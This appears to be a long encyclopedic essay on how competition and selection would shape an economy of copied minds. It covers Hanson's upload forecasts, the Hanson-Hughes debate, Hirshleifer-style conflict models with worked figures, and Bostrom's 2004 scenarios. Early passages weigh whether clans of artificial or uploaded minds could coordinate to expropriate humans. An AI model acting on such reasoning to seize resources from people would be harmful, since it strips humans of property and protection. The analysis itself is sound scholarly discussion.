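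He explained the reasoning in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Organising a robbery of some group takes a lot of resources, so the group must be rich enough to make it worthwhile. The first robbery makes the next one easier to organise, which frightens people who might otherwise have joined in. Victims with many ties to the rest of society will also hear of the plan early, fight back, and suggest that the robbers pick on somebody else. In another post there that month, he compared humans to a retiree choosing a country to live in. A retiree has few skills to offer and should care mainly whether the locals obey the law, not whether they share his values.

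A reader of the first post objected that genocide is not rare. Hanson had partly allowed for this by conceding that separated groups do fight, but his argument then depends on integration, which might be difficult. In 1994 he calculated that an upload in a body 7 millimetres tall could move and think about 260 times as fast as a human. A minute of a human's conversation would last more than four hours for the upload, so few humans would be among its best friends.

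The comparison is also weak because, unlike clan-mates, short people are mostly strangers to one another. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies of one saved mind could act together even without a legal system to enforce their agreements. Clan members also have less reason to worry about being next, because they can all tell who belongs to the clan. But if ten clans robbed humans together, each would still have to worry that the other nine would rob it next, unless it was stronger than all the others combined.

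*The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, applies the same reasoning to artificial minds but notes that it breaks down if one mind is so powerful that nobody else matters, if some minds can coordinate almost perfectly, or if the robbers settle on a rule that only minds of their own kind can own things. The essay's clearest example of robbers gaining from total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where colonists met a long-isolated people with far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with, a situation close to the separation Hanson warned about.

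### Who collects the debts

Hanson's forecast also assumes that lenders get their money back. He suggested that they could refuse credit to a deliberate defaulter's relatives, and that they could lend to a copy family as a whole. He also raised the possibility of holding all copies responsible for what any one of them did, with insurance to spread the fines. He pointed out that the law would have to allow such arrangements. Later writers developed the idea of shared responsibility into a kind of bond for good behaviour.

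Refusing credit would work well against a single cheat. In the example, a copy that defaults gains at most $50,000, while its clan needs about 83,000 new loans a year to replace worn-out computers, so its relatives have good reason to stop it. Refusing credit would work badly against a whole clan defaulting together. The 833,000 copies owe lenders about $6.8 billion a year, and replacing a tenth of their computers costs about $4.2 billion. If they stopped paying, they could buy the new computers with cash and have $2.6 billion a year left over, so losing credit permanently wouldn't hurt them. To deter the clan, a court would have to be able to seize its computers, or clients would have to stop hiring lawyers who had broken their own contracts.

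Humans who had lost their wages and lived on investments would depend on the same courts. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, biological humans would do quite well if they owned some capital and lost little of it to theft or trickery. The notes' author thought the risks of such losses fairly small. In the lawyers' trade, at least, those risks would depend heavily on whether courts could make the largest clan pay.

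### Hughes, Prisco and Brin

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hanson came across the passage in 2006, and the two argued by email for weeks. Michael LaTorra edited the exchange for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published it as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), with comments by the novelist David Brin and the futurist Giulio Prisco.

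Hughes read the essay as a forecast of a mass of poor uploads under a few rich ones. Hanson replied that he had said nothing about a ruling elite, and that his model was consistent with either high or low inequality among uploads. He also said he was describing a likely future, not recommending it. Hughes never quite believed this, because Hanson paid so little attention to democratic politics in the essay, but he eventually accepted Hanson's word.

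They disagreed more substantially about whether laws could change what selection favours. Hughes didn't dispute that an unregulated market would leave only the diligent workers and eliminate anyone who wanted a union. He wanted governments to change the conditions, for example by limiting copying, capping the working week at 50 hours, banning drugs that make workers loyal, and requiring every upload to spend at least 30 percent of its processing time on itself. He compared these measures to the laws that sent children to school instead of the factory, which reduced the economic incentive to have children.

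Hanson answered that any law that raised wages a lot would do so by preventing most uploads from existing. He counted that as a loss if their lives would have been worth living, whereas Hughes held that only people who already exist have rights. Hanson also doubted that anyone could enforce such a law. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. An upload called John Smith could hire 10,000 employees for $1 million a year, or he could make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. Since his copies wouldn't complain, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, and hoped that cheap surveillance would make it affordable.

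John Smith is an awkward example for Hanson's forecast. His copies are hard-working and loyal to one another, but they are breaking the law together. If the police can't find 10,000 hidden copies doing ordinary work, they will also struggle to find copies that belong to a thief or are escaping a debt. So the weak enforcement that defeats a minimum wage also makes predation easier.

Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor. Hanson asked which poor he meant, since a clan of a million badly paid copies might be poor per copy but rich as a whole, and humans could have much higher incomes than uploads but also need far more to live on. Hughes conceded that the problem of clans was serious and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

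Prisco worried that uploads would be enslaved. He imagined a person waking after a brain scan, chained to a chair that glows white hot whenever he slows down, perhaps with millions of copies in the same position. He argued that people have practised slavery whenever they could profit from it without consequences, so uploads would need both laws and technical protection, though some criminals would get around the protection. Hanson had warned of pirated copies in 1994, but piracy also affects his wage argument, because a pirate can ignore what a mind would agree to work for. In the lawyers' trade, a pirate with stolen copies could make money at any wage above $10,000, even if no free lawyer would accept less than $20,000. The most numerous minds might then be the easiest to steal and control, whether or not they were willing.

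Brin accepted most of Hanson's logic but concluded that predators would appear among the uploads. He compared their world to a simple sea full of fast breeders, where predators emerge, followed by others that eat those predators. He expected this to happen even if the humans who owned the computers forbade it, because the rare upload that stumbled on a way to prey on others would gain "sudden and unstoppable advantages". He suggested taxing rapid copying or making the uploads' environment more complicated, so that carefully raising a few offspring would work better than making many copies. The journal printed no reply from Hanson to either commentator.

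The analogy doesn't support the word "unstoppable", though. Predators run short of prey as they multiply, much as a hawk's advantage shrinks as hawks become more common. Unlike plankton, workers could also hire guards or sue. An upload economy might always have some predators and still consist mostly of workers, unless the predators could seize computers faster than the workers could build and defend them.

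## Taking versus making: insecure and unowned resources, 1991–1998

Whether predators could seize computers faster than workers could build and defend them depends partly on how much effort everyone puts into seizing and defending. Unlike the hawk-dove game, the models that economists built in the 1990s make each party divide limited resources between production and weapons or guards. Trygve Haavelmo had modelled this choice in 1954. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2007), his model had no noticeable influence, and the subject grew only when Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took it up decades later.

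"Fighting" has a broad meaning in this work. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* includes lawsuits, election campaigns, industrial disputes and sibling rivalries. For clans of copied minds, fighting would include hacking, guarding data centres and lobbying for a law that transferred someone else's property to the clan.

### How much ten clans would spend on fighting

The main tool is the contest success function, a formula that turns each party's fighting effort into its share of the winnings. In the usual version, a party's share is its effort to the power *m*, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts to the power *m*. The exponent *m* measures how decisive conflict is. If a clan fights twice as hard as its only rival, it gets 59 percent of the prize when *m* is 0.5, 67 percent when *m* is 1 and 80 percent when *m* is 2. The share can also stand for the chance of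 winning the whole prize, which gives the same winnings on average.

Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) put this formula into an economy where the parties also produce. Suppose *N* equal clans each have *R* hours of computing time. Each spends *F* hours fighting and *R* − *F* producing. All output goes into a single pool, which the clans divide according to how many hours each spent fighting.

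One more hour of fighting has two effects on a clan. It raises the clan's share *p* by a proportion *m*(1 − *p*)/*F*. It also shrinks the pool by one hour's output out of *N*(*R* − *F*). The clan stops adding to its forces when the two proportions are equal:

*m*(1 − *p*)/*F* = 1/[*N*(*R* − *F*)]

Since the clans are identical, each one's share is 1/*N*. Putting that in and multiplying out gives *F* = *m*(*N* − 1)(*R* − *F*), so the fraction of its means that each clan spends on fighting is

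*F*/*R* = *m*(*N* − 1)/[1 + *m*(*N* − 1)]

| Decisiveness *m* | 2 clans | 10 clans | 100 clans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

With *m* at 1 and 100 hours per clan, two clans each spend 50 hours fighting and take home 50 hours' worth of goods. If one cut its fighting to 40 hours, the pool would grow to 110, but its share would drop to 44 percent and it would get 48.9. Ten clans each spend 90 hours fighting and take home 10 hours' worth. More rivals lead to more fighting and leave each clan with less, because a clan gets back only 1/*N* of whatever it adds to the pool.

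Every clan in this model both works and robs, not by temperament but because a clan that only worked would lose everything it made. So before asking which minds selection favours, we need to know how much of a clan's output others can seize.

In Hirshleifer's model, the clans fight over everything they produce, which is extreme. If locks and courts protect nine tenths of each clan's output, the same calculation for ten clans, with *m* at 1, gives 9 hours of fighting out of 100 instead of 90. If they protect half, it gives 45. Courts that are far from perfect could therefore prevent most of the waste.

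Trade would reduce fighting less than people often hope. Heley's *The Paradox of Power* (2022) sets out Hirshleifer's equations, which include a number that rises as the parties depend more on one another's products through trade. Among equal clans, this number drops out of the formula for fighting, because dependence makes producing and grabbing from the pool more valuable in the same proportion. That result assumes that robbery doesn't interrupt trade. If victims stopped dealing with the robber, as Hanson expected lenders to do, dependence would restrain robbery.

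*N* is the number of parties that decide separately, however many minds each contains. A million copies that each fought for themselves would waste nearly everything. If they formed ten loyal clans, they would waste 90 percent, and with two clans they would waste 50 percent. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a similar result for ordinary groups. Forming groups reduces conflict overall, but members then quarrel over their winnings, which limits how large a group is worth forming. Copies who trusted one another could avoid much of that quarrelling, so their loyalty would save resources even if they treated outsiders no better.

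### Poor and unproductive clans fight harder

Suppose two clans are equally good at production and *m* is 1, but one has 140 hours and the other only 60. An extra hour of fighting wins each clan the same amount and reduces output by the same amount, so each fights for 50 hours. That leaves the richer clan 90 hours for production and the poorer one 10. They split the output of 100 evenly, even though the poorer clan began with less than half as many hours as its rival.

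Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power, and he thought it helped explain why governments redistribute income from the rich to the poor. It depends on conflict being fairly indecisive. If *m* were 6, the poorer clan would put all 60 hours into fighting, the richer one would respond with about 76, and the richer clan, with 70 percent of the hours, would get about 80 percent of the output. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested these predictions on people in a laboratory and found support for the paradox. Some of the participants changed partners every round, while others kept the same one.

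A very poor party gains much less. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze a fight over a prize that neither side produces. If the prize is worth 100 and both sides have at least 25 to spend, each spends 25 and has an average net gain of 25, however unequal their resources. If the poorer side has less than 25, it gains less than its rival. With only 4, it spends all of it, its rival spends 16, and their average net gains are 16 and 64. Humans facing large clans might well be in the position of the party with 4.

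Differences in productivity matter more for who would multiply. Suppose two clans have 100 hours each, but the first makes four times as much per hour. The first clan gives up four times as much output for each hour it fights, so it fights less. With *m* at 1, it spends about 42 hours fighting and the other spends about 83. Together they produce a pool of 250, of which the productive clan gets 83 and the unproductive one 167. If each could keep what it made, the productive clan would have 400 and the other 100.

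So where property is insecure, selection can work directly against industriousness. The productive clan's skill enriches its rival, which can then pay for twice as many new copies. Skaperdas's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992) similarly found that a party's power falls as the market value of its resources rises, other things being equal. Hanson's forecast that lenders would seek out the most productive minds therefore depends on those minds being able to keep what they earn.

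However, people may fight harder for things they have made. In Eswaran and Neary's evolutionary model, natural selection gives the maker of an object a stronger desire for it than a would-be thief has, so the maker fights harder for it. Such an instinct would narrow the gap in the example above but would have to be very strong to reverse it.

### Selection can reward losses that hurt a rival more

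The formulas so far assume that each clan wants as much as possible for itself. Selection among a few clans would favor even more fighting, because it depends on how fast a clan grows relative to the others. In the earlier example of two equal clans, each fights for 50 hours and gets 50. If one raises its fighting to 60 hours, the pool shrinks to 90 and it gets 49.1, slightly less than before. But its rival gets only 40.9, so if there are no other clans, selection favors the aggressor, which is now 20 percent richer.

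In a single shared pool, whoever fights a little harder always gets a larger share than the rest, so selection keeps raising the level of fighting even as the pool shrinks. But in a world of a thousand separate pairs, the clan that got 49.1 falls behind the 1,998 clans in other pairs that still get 50.

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, found the same tendency in decisions about whether to start a war. When there are few players, such as the countries of one region, they evolve to reject some peaceful divisions that a purely self-interested player would accept. A copied population might consist of a few very large clans, and the effect would be strongest there.

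Patience could also make war more likely. Rivals can often avoid the destruction of a battle by comparing their forces and dividing the prize accordingly, though they still have to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that such settlements leave both sides intact, so the same standoff returns every year, whereas a victory now could end it. A party that cares enough about the future may therefore choose war even when settling is better today. The patient lineages that selection favours among investors might thus also be the most willing to fight one decisive war, provided it did not put the whole lineage at risk.

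### When anarchy lasts

Economists use "anarchy" for a situation in which people can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Hirshleifer (1995) argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that it can be orderly, though fragile. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals. In this paper the parties fight over resources such as land and then produce with whatever they hold.

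He found that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. The first is that *m* is low enough for extra fighting to bring strongly diminishing returns. Suppose two clans fight over all the world's computers every year, each putting the same fraction of its computers into the fight, and one starts with twice as many as the other. If *m* is 0.5, the larger clan has about 1.4 times as many after one year and 1.2 times as many after two, so the clans approach equality. If *m* is 2, it has 4 times as many after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three, and anarchy ends because one clan owns nearly everything.

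The second condition is that the parties' incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive. This is a problem where competition has pushed pay down to the cost of running a copy. In the lawyers' trade, where a copy costs $10,000 a year to run, a clan whose lawyers earn $12,000 can pay for only one guard for every five lawyers, and a clan whose lawyers earn $10,000 can't pay for any. If the courts failed when pay was that low, clans would have to shut down lawyers to run guards.

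Suppose the trade settled at one guard per lawyer. The clients' $10 billion a year would then support 500,000 lawyers and 500,000 guards, and a lawyer's pay could not fall below $20,000, because it would have to support both the lawyer and a guard. There would be as many minds as in the peaceful economy, but half would be copies of whoever made the best guard, and clients would get half as much legal work.

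When either condition fails, Hirshleifer expected anarchy to break down into either "amorphy", his term for a formless state without stable holdings, or something more organised, such as a hierarchy. A single ruler would reduce the fighting but might not leave the workers much of what they made.

### Cheap defence and peace without weapons

In the models so far, the same effort serves for both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) separates the two by letting people divide their resources among production, offensive weapons and fortifications. It examines whether there can be an equilibrium in which nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and property is completely secure.

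A simple version shows how that can happen. An owner has goods worth 100 and spends *w* on a wall, and a thief then spends *a* on an attack. The thief gets the fraction *ea*/(*w* + *ea*) of the goods, where *e* is the effectiveness of attack against walls. If *e* is 0.1, a wall that costs 10 is enough to deter the thief. The first unit spent on an attack would bring in only 0.99, and each further unit would bring in less, so the owner keeps everything for a tenth of its value. The same wall also deters nine separate thieves, because each would lose by attacking, whereas in Hirshleifer's model every additional rival means more fighting.

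If *e* is 2, a wall that deterred all theft would cost 200, more than the goods are worth. The owner does best by spending 12.5 and losing three quarters of the goods. The thief spends about 19 and comes out 56 ahead, while the owner comes out 12.5 ahead. Easier attack would therefore favour lineages that steal over lineages that produce, and easier defence would do the reverse. Trager (2024) modelled states instead of thieves in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, and likewise found that shifting the advantage from defence to attack takes them out of a peaceful equilibrium.

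Copied minds could be easy to defend in storage, because encrypting them takes very little computation and breaking good encryption takes a great deal. But a running mind needs a building, a power supply and cooling, which may be easier to destroy or capture than to protect.

Skaperdas showed that peace is possible even between parties who meet only once and have no property rights. Whether they arm depends on what a small force can do to an unarmed rival. In the usual formula, the result depends on the ratio of the two forces, so even a tiny force takes everything from an unarmed rival, and neither party can safely stay unarmed. Hirshleifer's 1989 article compares this with a version in which the result depends on the difference between the forces, so a tiny force brings only a slight advantage.

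For example, suppose one clan's share is 1/(1 + e^(−*kD*)), where *D* is its lead in hours of fighting and *k* measures how much a lead is worth. Two unarmed clans with 100 hours each produce 200 and get 100 apiece. If *k* is 0.005 and one of them spends an hour on fighting, its share rises to 50.1 percent but total output falls to 199, so it gets 99.7 and loses by arming. If *k* is 0.02, it gets 100.5, and the clans will start to arm. With two clans, arming begins to benefit a clan when *k* exceeds 0.01. With ten clans, that threshold is one-ninth as high, so this kind of peace also gets harder to keep as the number of parties grows.

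Skaperdas stresses that one side can dominate the other even when they cooperate. Some later work on the difference formula found the same. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* identifies four equilibria: peace, submission, insurgency and war. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extended the analysis to many parties and found that when chance plays a large enough part in the outcome, at most one party puts any resources into fighting. A population of clans that never fought might therefore include one armed clan that the rest did not challenge.

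These results depend heavily on the formula, and there is little evidence about which formula is right. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that they knew of no empirical estimates of any of the formulas. The models can show which features of a world would reward taking rather than making, such as decisive conflict, many rivals and attacks that take little effort, but not whether a world of copied minds would have those features.

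### Racing for what nobody owns

People can also waste resources on competition without robbing anybody. Suppose ten clans race to claim an asteroid worth 100, and each clan's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on the race. Each clan then spends 9, for a total of 90. In *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, Cornes and Hartley (2001) showed that for a wide class of contests, total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of contestants grows, even when the contestants are unequal.

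Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what would happen if such a race went on for a very long time and only the winners of each stage could enter the next. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. In his model, small ships called seeds land at stars and grow into colonies, which later launch more seeds towards stars farther out. The first seed to land keeps the star. Hanson thought property rights in unclaimed stars would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists differ in their values, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

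Suppose a colony starts with enough wealth to build one seed, and its wealth doubles every year. Stars worth settling are 20 light-years apart, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one seed in 128 survives the trip. A colony that waits seven years can launch 128 seeds, of which one survives, while a colony that waits ten years can launch 1,024, of which eight survive.

The first lineage multiplies eightfold every generation, but the second reaches new stars sooner because its generations last 47 years instead of 50. After 50 generations, 1,000 light-years out, the second lineage is 150 years ahead and has already claimed the stars in its path, so the first lineage's extra seeds arrive at occupied stars. More generally, any lineage that multiplies at the front could give up some of that growth to launch earlier or fly farther. Some branch of it eventually will, and that branch becomes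 the new front. Hanson's first result is that this process stops only when, on average, one seed from each colony survives to found another.

At that point colonies have no wealth to spare. A colony that spends half its wealth on art, comfort or looking after its members needs one more year to build 128 seeds. If its descendants do the same, after 50 generations they are 50 years behind, which is enough to lose every star at a shared frontier. Of every 128 seeds the winners build, 127 are destroyed on the way.

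Hanson also worked out how much the colonists would spend on sturdier ships. If the danger per light-year is constant, doubling a seed's resistance changes its chance of survival to the square root of the original chance. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive, one in a million of the tougher seeds would, so a colony would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each. The colonists would also be endlessly patient about any investment whose returns kept up with the front.

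The winners of this race take unowned resources rather than stealing or trading for them. They could be honest with one another, yet they turn nearly everything they reach into fuel for the next step. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He mentioned that the same reasoning might apply to companies spreading through a space of possible ideas and designs. It could also apply to clans racing for patents or data centre sites, though those races might end after a few rounds, before selection had much effect.

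### How much would the fastest lineages get?

Hanson's paper quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who had argued that selection would favour peaceful civilisations. They thought that violent ones would destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so only those least inclined to aggression would last long enough to colonise the galaxy. Even if they were right, Hanson's result would still hold, because it requires no violence. A civilisation that had abolished war could still contain one colony that launched its seeds a year early.

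A better objection is that the hasty lineage wins everything only where the lineages share a frontier. Suppose the colony that spent half its wealth on living well had set off in the opposite direction from its hasty rival. It would travel about 2 percent more slowly and, because volume grows with the cube of distance, would at any given time have reached about 94 percent as large a volume of space. The speed of light further limits the advantage of haste. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy and saves nine years on a journey of 1,000 light-years.

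The result depends on how thoroughly lineages mix. If a single wave starts from one planet and every region of it contains some colonists who value speed most, small differences are decisive. If a few large lineages claim separate regions early on, each can keep other values. Mutation could still threaten these lineages by producing a branch that valued speed more, unless copying kept values very stable over thousands of years.

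Most of the settled volume would also eventually lie far behind the frontier. Hanson expected colonists there to have inherited their ancestors' hurry, and so to leave as soon as they could instead of building lasting civilisations. But he acknowledged that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences might follow and use what the first wave had left. He estimated that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 percent of the first one's speed, would have reached about half the volume the first had reached. He called his neglect of such waves perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis, and left property rights, other forms of coordination and gradual changes in the colonists' values for future work.

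Astronomical observations have not yet clearly tested Hanson's model. It predicts a distant, visible "wall" of colonisation, a nearby shortage of resources that could support fast growth, and perhaps some rubbish where those resources used to be. He wrote that astronomers had neither observed these things nor looked carefully enough to rule them out. An empty sky could be explained just as easily by civilisations being very rare.

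In an essay on how our descendants would settle space, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities on the frontier depends on how strongly those descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". An authority that wanted to prevent the race would have to act before the first ships left, because a ship with a head start at close to the speed of light is almost impossible to catch. It would also have to stop nearly every launch, since a single lineage that escaped could found the whole frontier. Hanson thought a minimum wage for uploads would fail because of an easier version of this task.

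## Bostrom's 2004 warning: peaceful competition can also go badly

Hanson's colonists waste nearly everything they reach without robbing anyone, because nobody owned it before them. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that ordinary commerce among copied minds could turn out just as badly. He describes two futures in which the winners work hard and pay for what they use, but most of what people now value has disappeared. He offered these not as predictions but to undermine what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced better and better forms of life and will go on doing so. The long record of progress on Earth is weak evidence for that view, because even if life died out early on 999 planets in every 1,000, anyone able to look back on its history would be on the planet where it survived.

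### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

In the future that Bostrom calls "the mindless outsourcers", engineers learn to isolate faculties of uploaded minds, such as arithmetic or language, and connect faculties taken from different people. Uploads find that renting a faculty costs less than keeping their own. They start by renting arithmetic and eventually hire "executive-modules" to make their personal decisions. Uploads that keep all their faculties fall behind the others.

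Among lawyers, this could happen without any crime. Suppose competition has already pushed pay down to $10,000 a year, the cost of running a copy, and an assembly of rented modules can then do the same work for $8,000. Pay falls towards $8,000, and at that level a lawyer with a complete mind loses $2,000 a year. She must either outsource her faculties too or shut down when her savings run out.

Most people assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff. Bostrom thought that assemblies of modules might also feel nothing. If so, a society could be rich, inventive and honest without anyone in it to benefit.

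This future depends on whether modules work better when mixed than in their original minds and whether the mixtures would be conscious, and nobody knows either. Bostrom allowed that a mathematics module might have to fit its language module so closely that minds of roughly human size remained the most efficient, but he saw no strong reason to expect this. The outsourcers would probably come well after the first emulations, because taking a brain apart into working faculties requires much more understanding than copying it.

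In Bostrom's other future, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers are still conscious. They have given up games, art, love and conversation because none of these raises output, and spend their time on "work of a drab and repetitive nature". A later talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, adds that competition might also remove concern for the weak, which would harm outsiders as well as the workers.

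Bostrom took these futures seriously because human tastes that were useful to our ancestors may not be useful to our descendants. Selection has not adapted those tastes even to present conditions. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly anyone does. Bostrom thought a population of uploads might double in days by copying, which would let selection catch up quickly. A population that doubled every week would be more than four quadrillion times as large after a year. No welfare programme could keep supporting such growth, because even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a fixed power of time.

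Bostrom doubted that fun would survive as a way of showing off. A mind might advertise its abilities by writing poetry in its spare time, as a peacock advertises its health with a tail that only a healthy bird can grow. But much animal display is for attracting mates, which copies don't need. Professional lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and auditors might one day inspect a mind directly. Display can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

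History offers some support for Bostrom's worry. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of early farmers, who were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they replaced. Farming fed more people on the same land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. The fighting makes this an imperfect example of peaceful competition, but it shows that a way of life can spread while making people worse off.

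Kindness can also help a group grow. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, reports the sociologist Rodney Stark's argument that Christians in the Roman Empire survived two plagues at higher rates partly because they looked after one another. In Stark's account, their numbers rose from about 1,000 in the year 40 to 34 million in 350, or about 40 percent a decade. Some good things, like the lawyers' weekly day off, bring benefits that make up for the time or effort they take, but we can't tell from Bostrom's argument how many do.

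### Losing ground while getting richer

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that stay conscious and keep doing things they value for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, which do only what helps them multiply. Eudaemonic agents could lose by running out of resources and dying out. They could also lose while keeping everything they own, and even growing, if their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom counts this second outcome as a disaster too, because fitness-maximisers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives.

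Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it earns. The other spends some of its income on music and days off that bring in nothing, so its wealth doubles slightly less often. The table gives the second lineage's share of their combined wealth after the first has doubled its wealth 10, 40 or 100 times.

| Growth rate given up for leisure | After 10 doublings | After 40 doublings | After 100 doublings |
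|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 48% | 43% | 33% |
| 5 percent | 41% | 20% | 3% |
| 10 percent | 33% | 6% | 0.1% |

Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth, and one gives up 10 percent of its growth rate. By the time its rival has doubled 40 times, the slower lineage is about 69 billion times richer than it was at the start. But it owns only 6 percent of the total, even though it has never lost a computer.

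The number of doublings matters as much as the cost of leisure. Forty doublings multiply wealth by about a trillion and, at one a week, would take about nine months. A hundred doublings multiply it by more than a million trillion trillion, and there might not be enough matter within reach for that. If growth hits such a limit early, a lineage with cheap pleasures can keep a large share.

### Why Bostrom doubted that a market would protect them

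Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that enjoyments such as music would survive in a free market just because people who value them can pay for them. One is that property rights may fail. Fitness-maximisers that became powerful enough could rob everybody else, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to be less productive, so resources would flow mostly from them to the fitness-maximisers.

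Hirshleifer's paradox of power suggests that this flow isn't certain. If fighting is fairly indecisive, a clan that plays for 20 hours in every 100 would end up level with one that never rests, though both would be much poorer than if each could keep what it made. The clan that never rests would get ahead, as Bostrom feared, only if fighting were more decisive.

Values may also drift. Uploads could avoid copying errors by checking each copy against its original before running it, but they would find it harder to predict how new abilities, new ideas or long experience would change a mind. Bostrom suggested a "safety pact", in which an upload gives a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any change that the earlier self would have rejected. He still thought that preventing fitness-maximisers from arising was hopeless as a complete solution, because some people alive today would already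 give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and they would only have to upload.

Even people who all want eudaemonic minds to survive may fail to pay for it, because of what economists call the free-rider problem. Suppose a million people each value every extra dollar in a fund for such minds at a hundredth of a cent. Together they value that dollar at $100, but whoever gives it gets back only a hundredth of a cent's worth of satisfaction. So nobody gives, and the eudaemonic minds disappear although everyone would have preferred to save them.

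### War, alliances and a single ruler

Bostrom argued that the less efficient type might survive even if property rights collapsed completely, although when two species compete for the same food, the less efficient one usually dies out. Minds can make alliances, and he didn't expect the eudaemonic agents to be all on one side. Advanced minds might also be able to commit permanently to an alliance by letting their allies scan their minds and alter their motives.

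If two coalitions each controlled 45 percent of the world's computers and unattached eudaemonic agents controlled the other 10 percent, both coalitions would need those agents, who could demand a guaranteed place in the peace in return for joining. The winners could not go back on the promise afterwards, so the eudaemonic agents on their side would be permanently safe. This protection depends on the war being close, because a coalition that already had 80 percent would have little reason to bargain. Eudaemonic agents who joined the losing side might get nothing. Bostrom also had to assume that nobody used a weapon that killed everyone.

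The victorious alliance would have become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. He preferred to create one without the war. He thought only a singleton could steer selection, because any smaller power that tried would fall behind.

For example, suppose half of a country's wealth belongs to fitness-maximisers and grows at 10 percent a year, while the other half belongs to eudaemonic agents and grows at 9 percent. If the fitness-maximisers pay the others a yearly tax of half a percent of their wealth, both halves grow at 9.5 percent and neither type displaces the other. But a neighbouring country made up entirely of fitness-maximisers still grows at 10 percent, and doubles its wealth relative to the first country in about 150 years. If wealth doubled every week instead of every seven years, this would take about five months.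 Bostrom added that a country that foresaw this might abandon its tax before it had lost anything.

A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could keep the tax indefinitely. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It could allow fitness-maximisers, many of which might be useful, as long as they didn't reduce the resources available to eudaemonic agents. To control distant colonies, it could send out only settlers with a deep desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on.

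Hanson's 2021 post *On Evolved Values* makes the most damaging objection, that a world government would change what selection favours without stopping it. If officials decide who may copy, lineages that are good at winning over officials will spread. The tax in the example would have the same weakness. If the government paid money to every mind that could demonstrate a love of music, selection would favour minds that passed the test with the least effort, whether or not they enjoyed anything. Bostrom required a singleton to regulate its internal affairs so that nobody could overturn its constitution, but he didn't explain how the regulators would stay ahead of lineages adapting to them.

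Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* considered a lighter rule, under which a whole clan would get one vote and have to support its own copies. Clans that copied recklessly would impoverish only themselves. Other commenters pointed out that someone would still need enough power to protect less efficient clans from more efficient ones. The rule also wouldn't do much for the average mind. If nine clans had 100 comfortable members each and a tenth had a million poor ones, more than 99.9 percent of all minds would be poor.

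Assadi accepts most of Bostrom's reasoning but argues that a world government is not the only solution. Independent powers might coordinate well enough to forbid practices that all of them dislike, perhaps using reliable lie detectors. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its faster-growing neighbours. Easy defence would save eudaemonic agents from extinction, but their share would still shrink as long as the neighbours had unclaimed resources to expand into.

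Someone might give a world government a 40 percent chance of arising, strong coordination a 30 percent chance if there is no world government, and easy defence a 30 percent chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 percent. If they also believe that competition would shape the future in that case, they would have to give at least a 29 percent chance to a future that almost nobody would have chosen.

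A singleton could also be worse than the competition it replaced. Bostrom acknowledged that it might become a permanent, oppressive global regime, and said that his argument did not settle what anyone should do now. Vallinder warns against fixing values or institutions too early, even with good intentions, because human societies have improved largely by trying different arrangements and copying the ones that worked. People today think almost every earlier period had some defective values, and future generations will probably think the same of ours.

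### Growing first and enjoying it later

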